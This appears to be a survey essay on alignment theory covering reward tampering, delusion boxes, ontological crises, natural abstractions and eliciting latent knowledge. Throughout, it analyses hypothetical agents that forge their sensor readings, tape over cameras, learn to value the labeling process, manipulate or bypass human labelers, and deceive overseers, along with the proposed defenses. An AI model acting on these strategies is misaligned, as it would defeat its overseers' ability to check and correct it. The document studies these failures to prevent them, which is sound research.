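The agent can lose on purpose and set its reward signal to 1. Only the hypothesis that losing is good would explain a reward of 1 after a loss, so the agent becomes certain of that hypothesis and values the loss at 1. It values a neutral position at 0, so it prefers to lose. Everitt and Hutter prove that without a further restriction, such an agent is equivalent to an ordinary reinforcement learner.

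The agent goes wrong because it takes the distortion into account when it predicts the reward but ignores it when it interprets the reward. The restriction forces the two to agree. Let B(r | s) be the agent's probability of receiving reward r in state s, including any distortion. Let C(r | s) be the total probability of the utility functions that assign the value r to s. The agent may take an action only if

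B(r | s) = C(r | s)

for every reward r and every state s that the action might bring about. If the agent loses and fixes its signal at 1, then B(1 | s) is 1 but C(1 | s) is only 1/3, so the restriction rules the action out. For all permitted actions, the expected probability of each utility function after the reward equals its probability before, which is a version of Armstrong's conservation of expected ethics. The value of an action then reduces to

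V(a) = Σ over s and u of B(s | a) · C(u) · u(s)

The formula no longer includes the observed reward. Losing is now worth 2/3 · (−1) + 1/3 · 1 = −1/3, so the agent prefers the neutral position. It can still learn from the reward it receives. Everitt and Hutter compare this to looking into a fridge, where a person learns whether there is milk by seeing inside, not by deciding to look.

A small simulation tested the idea with 20 states, seven possible rewards and ten utility functions. An ordinary reinforcement learner always chose a state that distorted its reward to the maximum of 3. Under most settings, the restriction left the other agent with only undistorted states to choose from.

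The designer doesn't have to list the ways in which an agent might tamper, but the restriction has several costs:

- B and C must agree in all undistorted states, and how to ensure this reliably is an open question. One method derives C from states that the designer knows to be undistorted. Two such states were enough in the simulation, but the minimum number is the number of utility functions divided by the number of possible rewards. A thousand utility functions and ten rewards would require at least 100.
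- One improbable state in which B and C differ is enough to rule out an otherwise useful action. Everitt and Hutter ask whether the equality could hold on average instead. They also have to assume that at least one permitted action exists.
- If one of the candidate utility functions values the reward signal itself, it will fit every reward, distorted or not, and the agent may again have a reason to tamper.

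Like the theorem about forged readings, this result covers only a single action. Over many steps, an agent that maximized V(a) directly and updated C after each reward would have a slightly different utility function at each step. It would try to prevent its own learning so that its later selves kept its present utility function.

### Would the agent rewrite its utility function?

An agent that could modify itself might also change its utility function so that delusion would pay. Hibbard's Proposition 4 says that it will not. At each step, his agent chooses both an action and the policy it will follow afterward. If a policy π responds to the history h with action a′ and next policy π′, its value is

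v(π, h) = u(h) + γ · v(π′, ha′)

where γ is the discount factor. The agent's own policy, π\*, chooses the pair with the highest value. The agent uses its present utility function u for every comparison, even if the new policy would serve a different one.

The proof is by contradiction. Suppose π\* at some point switches to another policy because switching has a strictly higher value than staying. The value after an action is an average over the possible next observations, so the other policy must be worth more than π\* after at least one of them. At that point, u(h) and γ are the same for both policies, so the other policy must make a better next choice than π\*. But π\* makes the best choice by definition, so switching can't have had a higher value.

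Hibbard needs three assumptions. The discount factor must be constant. The environment must not be able to read or change the agent's program, which excludes the setting in which Ring and Orseau let the environment rewrite the agent's code. Finally, the agent must change its policy only for a strict improvement, because otherwise it could switch to a policy that is equally good by its present utility function. Hibbard considers this last assumption reasonable because self-modification takes effort.

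The proposition holds for any utility function, including those that favor the delusion box, and it does not prevent the world model from changing. Hibbard explains that an agent can't evaluate a more accurate model by looking forward, because it would have to use its existing model, so it has to choose models by looking back at its history. The utility function the agent preserves therefore includes the rule for choosing λ(h), and a robot that preserved this rule perfectly would still run the rigged test under the sofa.

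## How does a utility function find its target inside a learned model?

An agent that keeps its utility function intact will still pursue the wrong thing if the function picks out the wrong part of its world model. For example, a cleaning robot's learned model may have no variable labeled "floor". Hibbard's "specification", the description that identifies the goal variable, therefore has to match some structure in the learned model.

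### What the designer knows in advance

How much work the specification has to do depends on what the designer knows about the environment. Hibbard distinguishes three cases:

- The designer knows the environment completely, as in chess. The designer can then program the model in advance and write the utility function directly in its terms.
- The designer knows something about the environment, but it is too complex to program. The utility function then has to rely on specifications. Hibbard puts the physical world here.
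- The designer knows nothing about the environment. A model-based utility function is then impossible.

He doubts that any other kind of utility function would do better when the designer knows nothing. A designer who relies on received rewards assumes that rewards from the environment accurately indicate what the agent should do, even though this approach seems to require no knowledge. To define a goal on observations, the designer must know which observations mean success.

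A specification can be almost anything, including text, images, sounds or tables of numbers. For example, a designer could specify a person by name, address, physical description and recordings. Hibbard assumes that the utility function includes algorithms for finding the match, and points to research on recognizing people and objects, but he does not explain how the algorithms would work. His proof that an agent can compute the utility function requires only that the matching algorithm always stops, even if it finds nothing. The proof therefore doesn't show that the resulting score is the one the designer intended.

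### No match, several matches or the wrong match

One of Hibbard's examples is a utility function that gives 1 when John Smith is healthy. If nobody in the agent's model fits the description of John Smith, Hibbard expects the agent either to fail or to keep learning in case a match turns up. If several people fit, the agent needs a rule for choosing among them. The agent can at least detect both of these problems. If the description fits only the wrong person, the agent will look after that person's health without noticing the mistake.

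Hibbard's first example, the world with three hidden variables, shows how easily a match can fail. Two sensors show s and v, and the agent has to guess r. The specification is "the environment variable that is not observed", which picks out r because only r has no sensor. If the designer added a sensor for r, no variable would fit. If values took one step longer to travel from r to v, the model would need another hidden variable to store them on the way, and two variables would fit.

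The specification can also pick out the wrong variable even though the model predicts every observation correctly. Suppose the agent's model has no variable r but has a variable w, which is 1 when exactly one of r and v is 1. The model then needs these rules:

- s takes the value that w had, except for the random flips.
- v becomes 1 if exactly one of w and v was 1.
- w becomes 1 if an odd number of s, v and w were 1.

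This model predicts the sensors exactly as well as the original, but the unobserved variable is now w. The agent can work out w from its readings and guess it correctly every time, so its own score is perfect. But w equals r only when v is 0, which is true at three of the seven steps in the cycle.

Hibbard's agent avoids this mistake because it prefers short models. The original rules use the operation "exactly one of" once, and the rules with w use it three times. The specification therefore relies on the prior to find r, and in a programming language with different basic operations, the model with w might be shorter. Hibbard expects that designers of complex agents will know enough about the environment to write specifications that work. That seems reasonable for finding John Smith, but the designer would also have to anticipate how the agent will divide the world into variables.

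### When the agent changes its ontology

Even a correct match may not last, because an agent that keeps learning may replace its model. In *Ontological Crises in Artificial Agents' Value Systems*, Peter de Blanc (2011) considers an agent that has learned classical physics and aims to keep a region of space at a certain temperature. Its utility function defines temperature by the movement of atoms. If the agent adopts a quantum model that doesn't represent atoms as distinct objects, the function no longer has an input. De Blanc calls this an ontological crisis, where an ontology is the set of objects and variables a model uses to describe the world.

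His solution is to translate states of the new model into states of the old one and score the translation. Let φ(t | s) be the probability with which the new state s translates into the old state t. If U₀ is the old utility function, the new one is

U₁(s) = Σ over t of φ(t | s) · U₀(t)

To find φ, de Blanc also uses a second map, from old states to new ones, and looks for the pair of maps that best lets each model stand in for the other. The agent translates a new state into an old one, uses the old model to predict the result of an action, and translates that prediction back. It should match the new model's prediction, and the same should hold in the other direction. Translated states should also produce the same sensor readings. De Blanc measures each disagreement by the Kullback-Leibler divergence, which is 0 when two probability distributions are identical and grows as they differ. He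 adds up the disagreements and has a program adjust random starting maps in small steps until no further step lowers the total.

He tests the method on an agent that believes it is in a corridor with four cells. It can move left or right, and it can see whether it is at the left end, at the right end or in between. Its goal is to stand at the right end. It then discovers that the corridor has five cells. The table shows the best map from ten runs of the program, and the last column shows the same map applied to another goal.

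| New cell | Corresponding old cell | Utility if the goal was the right end | Utility if the goal was the second cell from the left |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| 2 | 2 | 0 | 1 |
| 3 | 2 or 3, with about equal probability | 0 | 0.50 |
| 4 | 3 | 0 | 0 |
| 5 | 4 | 1 | 0 |

In the old model, the cell at the right end was also the cell three steps from the left end. In the new model these are different cells, and the old utility function doesn't determine which one the designer meant. Under the map, the agent still wants to stand at the right end, where it can see the wall. This seems sensible, though De Blanc admits that one could, "stretching plausibility a bit", argue for the neighboring cell.

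De Blanc calls the method ad hoc, and several of its features are arbitrary. Every state counts equally, however rarely the agent visits it. The program also produced different maps in different runs, and those maps might give different goals. De Blanc observes that translating a state into the other model and back nearly recovers the original, but the middle cell of the new corridor returns to itself with a probability of only 0.28. Some map will always have the smallest total disagreement, even if it is a bad one, so the method cannot show when nothing matches. De Blanc also says that the method would take too much computation for large ontologies.

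### The limits of matching by predictive role

De Blanc's method identifies a state by its predictive role, meaning what the sensors show in that state and where each action leads from it. He wants the map to depend only on this structure, not on the states' names. This works for goals such as standing at the end of a corridor, because no other cell plays the same role.

The method fails for states whose roles are identical. Suppose both models contain a clean floor and a perfect fake, and no observation or action can tell them apart. The old utility function gives 1 to the clean floor and 0 to the fake. One map translates each state correctly and another swaps them, but both have the same total disagreement, so the method provides no basis for choosing the correct one. If it chooses the swap, the agent will value the fake and not the clean floor. Kosoy's restriction on goals avoids the swap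 by counting such states as one, but the agent then can't prefer the clean floor to the fake.

A designer could add information that is not about predictions, such as labels that both models share. But a model the agent has learned may have no such labels, which is why the agent needed a method of matching.

### Values in somebody else's model

The alignment researcher John Wentworth describes a related problem in which the two models belong to different minds. In *The Pointers Problem* (2020), he argues that people's values depend on latent variables, which people infer rather than observe directly, such as trees, cars and other people's happiness. A person may want somebody who went missing ten years ago to be living happily, yet never find out whether they are. An AI that wants to help should therefore aim at the variable itself, not the person's estimate of it.

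But the variable belongs to the person's model of the world, and may have no counterpart outside it. Wentworth asks what an AI should do for somebody who values the happiness of ghosts. If the AI plans with the person's model, it will make the person's mistakes, but a better model has no ghosts in it, so the utility function would have no input. The pointers problem is to find which variables in the world or in another model, if any, correspond to the ones a person cares about.

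Wentworth considers ways of learning the answer from people and finds each of them wanting:

- The AI could show people pictures of possible worlds and ask them to rank the worlds. But they would not penalize a genocide that none of the pictures showed, and the AI might conclude that they only want mass graves kept out of the news.
- It could ask them to rank its possible actions. They would then have to predict the consequences, and some actions might not fit into their models at all, as genetic engineering would not have fitted into a premodern person's.
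- It could watch what they do. Their choices reveal nothing about how much they value things that they cannot affect, such as the happiness of distant strangers.

Kosoy reviewed Wentworth's essay and found the problem important but "not that novel". She considers it very similar to de Blanc's ontological crisis. Wentworth uses networks of causes and effects instead of POMDPs, and considers translation from a person to an AI instead of one agent changing its ontology. Her main criticism is that Wentworth treats the person's model as fixed, although people learn. She thinks a person's model is better understood as a prior over many possible worlds, and that the utility function has to apply to all of them. She also refers readers to her own work on imperceptible rewards.

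She proposes doing this with a fixed, deliberately vague model on which the designer defines a reward function r. Every detailed hypothesis about the world must come with an interpretation map ι that assigns each of its states to a state of the vague model. The reward of a detailed state s is then r(ι(s)). For a cleaning robot, the vague model could have two states, clean and dirty, and a rule that scrubbing a dirty floor cleans it with a probability between 0.5 and 1. A hypothesis about individual grains of dust is admissible if it assigns every arrangement of grains to "clean" or "dirty" and its predictions about scrubbing stay within that range.

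De Blanc's agent changes its model and then looks for a translation, whereas Kosoy's agent only considers models that already have one. Kosoy's agent therefore keeps its goal, but it can't believe anything that contradicts the vague model. If scrubbing works only 30 percent of the time, no admissible hypothesis describes the floor correctly. Somebody also has to choose the interpretation maps, and two hypotheses might make identical predictions but classify the same grains differently. Kosoy leaves open what an agent can learn in such cases.

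Kosoy agrees with Demski that the AI should adopt the person's prior as well as the person's utility function, because the person could then rationally approve of running it. She says such an AI could still do better than a person who already acts almost optimally, because it can have different sensors and actions, including access to a programmable computer.

### Do different learners arrive at the same concepts?

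Translation would be much easier if people and machines tended to form the same concepts. In *Natural Abstraction Hypothesis*, Wentworth proposes that most human concepts summarize the information about one part of the world that is relevant far away from it, and he expects a wide range of minds to converge on approximately the same concepts. For example, examining one tree gives information about other trees, so even an alien with a very different model would have reason to notice what trees have in common.

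Wentworth and Lorell (2025), in *Natural Latents*, prove when one agent can be sure that another has its concept. Two agents, Alice and Bob, make the same predictions about two parts of the world, X₁ and X₂. Each explains the connection between the parts by a latent variable. Alice's variable is "natural" if it meets two conditions:

- Mediation: once Alice knows the variable, X₁ gives her no further information about X₂.
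- Redundancy: she can work out the variable from X₁ alone and also from X₂ alone.

The temperature of a gas at equilibrium is an example. Any sizable portion of the gas is enough to determine the temperature, and given the temperature, the detailed states of two separate portions are practically independent.

If Alice's variable is natural, she can compute it from whatever variable Bob uses. Both parts of the world contain the information she needs, and Bob's variable must include everything they share, since it explains their whole connection. The converse also holds. Bob could use X₁ or X₂ as his explanatory variable, so Alice can be certain of computing her variable from his only if she can compute it from either part alone, which is the redundancy condition.

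The theorem tolerates small errors. In one example, Carol flips a coin of unknown bias 1,000 times, notes which side came up more often, and repeats the experiment. Knowing the second batch leaves her with an average uncertainty of 0.058 bits about the majority side in the first, where one bit is the uncertainty of a fair coin flip. The theorem guarantees that knowing the coin's bias would leave at most about 0.12 bits of uncertainty about that majority.

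Some useful concepts are not natural. Suppose the left and right halves of a floor are each dirty half the time, independently of each other, and Alice's concept is "the whole floor is clean". If she sees dirt on the left half, she knows the whole floor isn't clean. If the left half is clean, she still has one bit of uncertainty, so her average uncertainty after checking the left half is 0.5 bits. Bob has no correlation between the halves to explain, so the theorem doesn't guarantee that he has any such concept. If somebody always mops the whole floor at once, Alice can tell from either half whether the whole floor is clean, and the concept is natural. Wentworth and Lorell acknowledge that natural latents do not always exist. Their theorem also requires the agents to agree on how to divide the world into X₁ and X₂.

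Sam Eisenstat's theory of condensation handles many concepts together. Demski explains it in *Condensation* (2025) with an information desk, where clerks must fetch every notebook whose tags include any of a visitor's questions, and the aim is to keep the fetched text short. Suppose fluid mechanics and population dynamics each take 50 pages, and both also require the same 100 pages on differential equations. If each subject's notebook includes those 100 pages, a visitor who asks about both subjects needs 300 pages. If the differential equations have their own notebook, the visitor needs only 200. Eisenstat proved that any two approximately efficient ways of organizing the same data use approximately equivalent latent variables. But the agents organizing the data have to start from the same questions, and a robot that needs to avoid obstacles may have different questions about a floor than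 its owner does.

These results help with goals that might otherwise match nothing in the model, but they do less to prevent a goal from matching the wrong concept. Two patches of a camera image can each reveal what the image shows, whether it is an image of the floor or of a picture taped over the lens. "Clean-looking image" can therefore be as natural a concept as "clean floor". A robot that has learned both concepts still needs a specification that picks out the floor.

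### Evidence from trained networks

Researchers have tested for convergence by comparing how neural networks represent the same data. A representation is the list of numbers a network computes for an input, such as an image or a caption. In 2024, Huh and colleagues proposed the Platonic Representation Hypothesis, the idea that models converge toward a shared representation of the world as they become more capable. Their measure, mutual nearest neighbors, takes the k inputs whose representations are closest to that of a given input in each network, and computes the fraction that the two networks have in common. If the networks share three out of ten on average, the score is 0.3.

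Gröger, Wen and Brbić (2026), in *Revisiting the Platonic Representation Hypothesis*, showed that such scores can rise simply because networks get bigger. They correct for this by shuffling which inputs correspond to each other and measuring how much similarity remains by chance. You, Jang and colleagues (2026), in *What Converges in the Platonic Representation Hypothesis?*, use the same correction and compute

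corrected score = (observed score − c) / (1 − c)

where c is a threshold that shuffled data rarely exceed. Suppose a small pair of networks has an observed score of 0.30 and a threshold of 0.20, and a large pair has 0.40 and 0.32. The observed score rises by a third, but the corrected score falls slightly, from 0.125 to 0.118.

After this correction, Gröger and colleagues found that convergence on several global measures largely disappeared. The models still agreed on which inputs are close neighbors, but not on how far apart those neighbors are. You and colleagues replied that the global measures compared distances, while the local one compared only which inputs are related. They therefore linked all inputs into one network with the shortest possible total length and checked which links two models shared. By this measure, larger models also converged globally, while agreement on distances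 remained much weaker. Their strictest distance test gives almost no credit to a link if the two models' distances differ by 1 percent, so failing it proves little. In *From Plato to Aristotle*, Shi, Han and colleagues (2026) point out that the correction itself can remove signs of global convergence when researchers apply it to the best-matching pair of layers, and they consider the question open.

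The kind of agreement between models matters for a utility function. If two models agree on neighbors but not on distances, the instruction "prefer the floors most similar to this example" might carry over from one to the other, while "give 1 to every floor within distance 0.2 of this example" might not. This matters for systems whose designers give them goals as images. The studies compare trained networks with each other on existing data. They do not test whether a goal still picks out the right thing after it is translated from one model to another, or after an agent begins searching for high-scoring states.

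### What makes a variable about the floor?

Even perfect agreement between two models would not settle what their variables represent. Landau and Keren (2026) make this objection to the Platonic Representation Hypothesis in *The Concept of Representation in ML*, drawing on a long debate in the philosophy of mind. The simplest theory in that debate is that an internal state represents whatever causes it. Jerry Fodor objected that a horse in poor light can cause the state that dogs usually cause. The theory can't explain why that state represents dogs and is sometimes mistaken, rather than representing "dog or horse in poor light" and always being correct. Fodor called this the disjunction problem. The theory also can't explain why the state represents the dog rather than the light the dog reflects.

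The same problem arises for the cleaning robot. Suppose a variable in its model becomes 1 when the floor is clean, but also when a picture of a clean floor covers the lens without the robot noticing. If the variable represents whatever makes it 1, it means "clean floor or unnoticed picture". The robot then makes no error in treating the picture as it would a clean floor, and the picture fulfills its goal.

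Teleosemantic theories, developed by Ruth Millikan and Fred Dretske, define what a state represents by its function. A state represents dogs if creatures evolved to use it for responding to dogs, so it is in error when a horse triggers it. Donald Davidson's "Swampman" thought experiment is a well-known difficulty for such theories. Lightning strikes a swamp and accidentally creates an exact physical copy of a person. The copy behaves just like the original, but these theories imply that its internal states represent nothing, because it has no evolutionary history.

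Artificial systems have no evolutionary history either. Landau and Keren therefore turn to Nicholas Shea, who holds that functions can also arise from learning and design. On his view, Swampman's states represent nothing definite at first but acquire content as he learns from success and failure. A robot's variable could then represent a clean floor because tracking clean floors helped the robot succeed during training.

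This would make the unnoticed picture an error, but it leaves a designer with two problems. If every clean-looking image during training came from a clean floor, a variable that tracked images would have been just as useful as one that tracked the floor, so the training history may not determine whether the variable represents the image or the floor. And even if philosophers agreed that it represents the floor, the robot would still act on its value when that value was wrong, so a theory of content can identify such errors without preventing them.

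Landau and Keren recommend studying what a representation does inside a system, including which other parts use it, and suggest that research into the internal workings of neural networks could help. A designer could apply this by testing the variable that a specification has picked out. For example, the designer could tape a picture of a clean floor over the camera lens while the robot watches. If the robot understands how this affects its camera, a variable that tracks the floor should keep its value, while one that tracks the image should change.

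## What if the agent learns the labeling or measuring process as its goal?

If a designer cannot write a specification that picks out "clean floor" in a learned model, the agent could learn the specification from examples of clean and dirty floors that a person has labeled. But the labels depend on the person as well as the floors, so the agent may learn to value whatever leads that person to say "clean". An agent with that goal has a reason to tamper with sensors even if its world model is perfect.

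### Three ways to teach a system about bridges

Demski's *Stable Pointers to Value II* (2018) considers a system that is supposed to learn bridge-building from examples. In the simplest version, a neural network learns to tell camera images of successful bridge-building from all other images, and the system acts to make the network classify what the camera sees as success. The system can then get that classification by playing a video of bridge-building in front of its camera. Its designers could add negative examples in which somebody puts a television in front of the camera, but they cannot foresee every trick, especially if the rest of the system keeps learning while the network stays fixed.

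In Demski's second version, the network classifies states of a world model instead of images. The system first learns the world model by trying to predict well, without any other goal. A separate classifier then learns which states of that model contain a properly built bridge. This is a model-based utility function with a learned specification, and Demski sees two advantages. If the system finds a trick that no example covered, the classifier should reject it because the predicted state contains no bridge. And if the system later changes its ontology, it can retrain the classifier on the original examples, redescribed in terms of the new model.

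In the third version, people also judge the system's hypotheses about what a bridge is. Demski proposes this because he thinks the second version has a flaw that more data of the same kind cannot fix.

### A hypothesis that always fits

A good enough world model also contains the people who label the examples. The designers want the classifier to learn "a bridge", but the hypothesis "a situation that people recorded for this system and labeled a bridge" will always fit the examples at least as well. Demski means the hypothesis to refer literally to the physical events that produced this particular dataset, not to what people would call a bridge in general.

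Negative examples cannot distinguish the intended hypothesis from the labeling hypothesis. Suppose the designers film a television playing a video of a bridge and label the scene negative. The intended hypothesis predicts this label because the scene contains no bridge, and the labeling hypothesis predicts it because people labeled the scene negative. A scene would count against the labeling hypothesis only if its label differed from the one people gave it.

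Arbital's *Look where I'm pointing, not at my finger* uses a chain of causes to describe the same difficulty. An AI has to put a strawberry on a pedestal. One person places objects there as examples, and a second person presses a button whenever she sees a strawberry. The strawberry causes her to see it, seeing it causes her to believe it is there, and that belief causes her to press the button. The designer wants the AI to value the strawberry at the start of this chain, but the labels come from the button presses at the end. A concept near the end fits the labels better because it reflects the effects of everything earlier in the chain. For example, if the second person slips on a banana peel and accidentally labels a scarf as a strawberry, the button press explains that label, while no fact about strawberries does.

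The AI cannot settle the matter by experiment either. If it puts a convincing plastic strawberry on the pedestal to test whether fakes count, the person presses the button, and the result favors the wrong hypothesis. *Advanced Artificial Agents Intervene in the Provision of Reward* (Cohen, Hutter and Osborne, 2022) reaches a similar conclusion about an idealized agent that learns its goal from what it observes. If people send the agent a large reward to show that they are satisfied with something in the world, it may conclude that sending the reward is what satisfied them, and "no observation can refute that".

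### What twenty wrong labels are worth

The advantage of the labeling hypothesis can be measured in bits. Suppose people label 1,000 floors as clean or dirty and get 20 of them wrong. The intended hypothesis, "the floor is clean", has to allow for these errors, and it does best by giving each label a 98 percent chance of being right. The probability of the whole set of labels is then

0.98⁹⁸⁰ · 0.02²⁰ ≈ 2⁻¹⁴¹

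Each wrong label lowers the hypothesis's log score by 5.6 bits, for a total of 113 bits. The 980 correct labels lower it by another 29 bits, because the hypothesis gives each of them a probability slightly below 1. A hypothesis about the labeling process that predicts every label, errors included, gives the same data a probability of 1, so it scores about 141 bits higher.

Under a prior like AIXI's, the labeling hypothesis therefore wins unless it takes over 141 bits more to describe than the intended one. That allowance grows with the amount of data:

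| Labels | Wrong labels | Advantage of the labeling hypothesis, in bits |
|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 0 | 0 |
| 1,000 | 1 | 11 |
| 1,000 | 20 | 141 |
| 10,000 | 200 | 1,414 |
| 100,000 | 2,000 | 14,144 |

If the labeling process takes 5,000 more bits to describe than a clean floor, the agent favors the intended hypothesis until it has about 35,000 labels, and then favors the hypothesis that the labeling process is the goal. Collecting more labels of the same quality therefore makes the problem worse.

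The length of the labeling process's description depends on what the world model already contains. Describing human psychology from scratch would take far more than 141 bits, but if the model already has a variable for the button, the classifier only has to point to it. The calculation also assumes that every error is predictable. A hypothesis about the button predicts all of them, because the press is part of the modeled state. A hypothesis about what the labeler believes would miss slips of the finger. If it predicted 10 of the 20 errors, the other 10 would still take about 81 bits to encode, and its advantage would fall to about 61 bits.

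The argument applies to a learner that compares every hypothesis by fit and length. A neural network doesn't make this comparison during training, so the numbers show which hypothesis the data favor and how strongly, but not which one a given network will learn.

### The tape again

Suppose the cleaning robot has learned the labeling hypothesis, and a person labels the floor by looking through the robot's camera. The robot's utility is 1 if she labels the floor clean and 0 otherwise. Its accurate world model predicts that tape over the lens will leave the floor dirty, but that she will see a clean floor and label it clean. With the same penalties as before, taping is worth 0.95 and scrubbing 0.70, the same values as for the robot whose utility depended on its camera images.

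Neither of the earlier arguments against the delusion box applies. The robot does not mistake the forged image for evidence about the floor, but its utility no longer depends on the floor. Everitt and Hutter's theorem about forged readings covers only utility functions that ignore the sensors, and the robot's utility function depends on them through the labeler.

If the person looked at the floor directly, tape would not help, and the robot would need another way to get the label. Arbital describes an AI that builds a small robot to run over and press the button. Adding a second person who can override the button only gives the AI another person to manipulate or bypass. A commenter on *Stable Pointers to Value II* pointed out that the labeler doesn't have to be present. An AI could learn the category "things that cause the human to include them" among the examples, and create stimuli that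 would hack a person's brain if anyone were alive to see them.

### Two reporters

The same problem arises when designers ask a system what it knows instead of giving it a goal directly. In *Eliciting latent knowledge*, Christiano, Cotra and Xu (2021) imagine an AI that guards a diamond in a vault. A predictor predicts what the vault's camera will show after a given sequence of actions, and the AI carries out the sequence whose predicted video people like best. Some sequences are too complicated for people to follow, and one of these might let a thief take the diamond while the camera shows a picture of it.

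To predict that video correctly, the predictor must somehow represent the tampering. Christiano and colleagues therefore add a reporter, a second network that reads the predictor's internal state and answers questions such as whether the diamond is still in the room. People train it on cases where they are confident of the answer, and hope that it will also be truthful in cases they cannot judge. Two very different reporters would do equally well in training:

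- The direct translator reads the answer off the predictor's state. If the predictor represents what is at every point in space, the translator finds the diamond's coordinates and checks whether they lie inside the vault.
- The human simulator takes the actions and the predicted video and works out what a person who saw them would conclude.

The two give the same answers wherever people judge correctly, but differ when a plan is good enough to fool people, which is when the designers most need the truth. If the designers use a human simulator's answers to choose plans, they are again selecting plans that tamper with the camera.

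People produced the training answers, so the human simulator is in a sense the correct account of them. Any systematic mistake in the answers favors it, just as wrong labels favor the labeling hypothesis. But Christiano and colleagues stress that even with every mistake removed, the human simulator fits the data as well as the intended reporter does. Something other than the data then has to determine which reporter the training finds.

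### An easy delusion box and a hard one

Demski had earlier divided wireheading into an easy problem and a hard one. In the easy problem, an agent that maximizes the output of its utility function edits that function to raise its output. Dewey's O-maximizer avoids this by judging the edit with its current function. In the hard problem, the agent is supposed to satisfy a person but manipulates the person into being easy to satisfy.

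Everitt asked Demski where the delusion box belonged, since judging plans with the current utility function does not stop an agent from forging its observations. Demski eventually answered that the delusion box also has an easy and a hard version. A model-based utility function solves the easy version, as long as the agent knows when it is in a box. The hard version arises because nobody can give the agent a perfect model of the world. Demski asked how to guarantee that an agent with an imperfect model avoids "generalized delusion boxes", but did not offer an answer.

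The robot whose model treated its camera as always accurate faced the hard version of the problem. A better model would have corrected that error, but it would not help a robot that has learned to value labels. It may even make this second mistake possible, because an agent has to understand its labelers before it can value what they do. Arbital warns that the problem may first appear when an AI passes some threshold of intelligence, after it has behaved well throughout its development.

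### Would a preference for simplicity help?

Designers can reduce the advantage that wrong labels give to human simulation. Christiano and colleagues suggest penalizing an answer only if people are confident that some alternative is better, and training a second AI to point out where a human judgment might be mistaken. They also suggest looking for the few examples that push the reporter toward human simulation, and checking or discarding them. If 10,000 examples were enough to train a truthful reporter, they estimate that the training could tolerate an error rate well below 1 in 10,000. They consider errors in the data less of an obstacle than the fact that, even without errors, a human simulator would score as well as a truthful reporter.

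A preference for simple reporters might break the tie in favor of the direct translator, which needs only a way to find each human concept in the predictor, while the human simulator needs a whole model of how people reason. But the length of the translation, unlike that of the human model, depends on the predictor. Christiano and colleagues illustrate this with the Game of Life, a grid of cells that live or die by three simple rules. In their example, people in that world see only how many cells are alive in each large region, and they think in terms of objects that move or flicker. A translator has to store the exact pattern of cells that makes up each object. If an object consists of 10,000 cells in no particular order, that takes about 10,000 bits. A human simulator only has to store how the object behaves, which might be "moves diagonally at speed 1" however many cells it has.

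The simulator may be shorter still if the predictor already models people, because the reporter could then reuse that part.

Christiano and colleagues go on to test other preferences, and find a case in which each one fails:

| What the designer penalizes | Why it should favor the direct translator | How the human simulator can still win |
|---|---|---|
| Slow answers | The translator can look up what the predictor has already worked out | With a large enough predictor, the looking up takes longer than human reasoning |
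| Reading variables that the predictor computes late | The theft comes before the video that shows or hides it | It may be clear that people will notice nothing before it is clear whether a theft will happen |
| Working with many different predictors | A translation fits only one predictor | The simulator can memorize its predictor and talk nonsense with any other |
| Inconsistent answers across cases | The simulator reports tampering in one case and misses it in a nearly identical one | It can learn to pass whatever consistency checks people are able to apply |

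In the second row's failure, a thief first rigs the camera so that it will always show the diamond, and will steal the diamond only if nobody can find out. Once the camera is rigged, the predictor can compute that people will believe the diamond is safe, but not yet whether the thief will steal it. A reporter that answers as soon as it finds either "the diamond is safe" or "people will think so" can answer sooner than a truthful one.

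The Alignment Research Center's *ELK prize results* describe another proposal, which rewards reporters whose answers are hard to predict or sensitive to changes in the predictor's state. A human simulator can get around this too, by using the predictor's state as a source of random numbers to pick one of the stories that fit the video.

These counterexamples show only that each proposal could fail. Christiano and colleagues want a method that works in the worst case, so they reject a proposal as soon as they can describe one plausible situation in which it fails. They do not claim that such situations are common, and they think the speed penalty might work with a cleverly chosen dataset. In 2021, Christiano put the chance that the worst-case problem has a solution at perhaps 50 percent.

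Arbital describes a more direct rule, which forbids the learner from explaining the labels in terms of the labeler's mind or the button. The learner might get around this rule by describing the object on the pedestal with properties so complicated that they amount to a model of how the labeler would react to it. Arbital says this problem "doesn't seem impossible to navigate", since an algorithm might detect such properties or limit the complexity of the concept.

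### Labels for worlds without labelers

Demski's own remedy is the third version of his bridge-builder. The system describes made-up situations, including worlds in which nobody is judging bridges, and people say whether each one contains a bridge. An imagined bridge in an empty world is still a bridge, though nobody in that world has labeled it, so this version is the first to provide examples that count against the labeling hypothesis.

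It does not count against every hypothesis about people. The table compares Demski's two hypotheses with a third, which resembles the human simulator.

| Example | Label people give | "It is a bridge" | "Somebody in that world labeled it a bridge" | "A person shown the description would call it a bridge" |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A real bridge | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| A television showing a bridge | No | No | No | No |
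| A pier that people mistook for a bridge | Yes | No | Yes | Yes |
| An imagined bridge in an empty world | Yes | Yes | No | Yes |

Only the last column matches all four labels. Without the pier, the intended hypothesis would match them too. So an agent that learned from imagined worlds would have no reason to press the button itself, but it could still have a reason to build something that people would wrongly call a bridge.

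Demski's remedy also requires the system to explain its hypothetical states in terms people understand, which he calls "its own pandora's box". Arbital similarly proposes that the AI ask people whether they meant strawberries or things that look like strawberries to them. It adds that the AI would have to ask in symbols or detailed descriptions, because a real trial always returns "yes, the button was pressed".

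Another option is to have someone who knows more do the labeling. Christiano and colleagues consider letting a person operate the vault, try to fool other people, and then label the results. She knows which trick she used, so a reporter that imitates an ordinary observer will get some of her cases wrong. But a reporter that reasons as well as possible with human concepts would get her cases right and still miss a trick that depends on physics no person understands. AI assistants could teach people that physics, though training the assistants might take far more computation than training the predictor did. People could also adopt whatever model predicts best, but that model might no longer contain anything they recognize as a diamond, and they would have to solve the ontology problem again before they could label anything.

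### Judging actions before they happen

All these proposals keep an agent that plans toward outcomes and try to improve its idea of a good outcome. Christiano has also proposed approval-directed agents, which choose each action by whether an overseer would approve of it. An overseer who understands the question would say no if asked whether the robot should tape over its camera, and the robot's choice does not depend on what she would say later, after looking at the forged picture.

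That protection depends on when the judgment is made. Oesterheld (2019) defines an approval-directed agent as one that maximizes the score an overseer gives it after it has chosen an action. If the score arrives only after the action has taken effect, the agent can still raise it by deceiving the overseer. In *"Act-based approval-directed agents", for IDA skeptics* (March 2026), Steven Byrnes builds on Demski's essay and puts the overseer inside the planning process. The agent uses a person's present judgment to evaluate a plan to brainwash that person, so the plan gets a low score. Byrnes points out that this design has the same structure as Dewey's O-maximizer.

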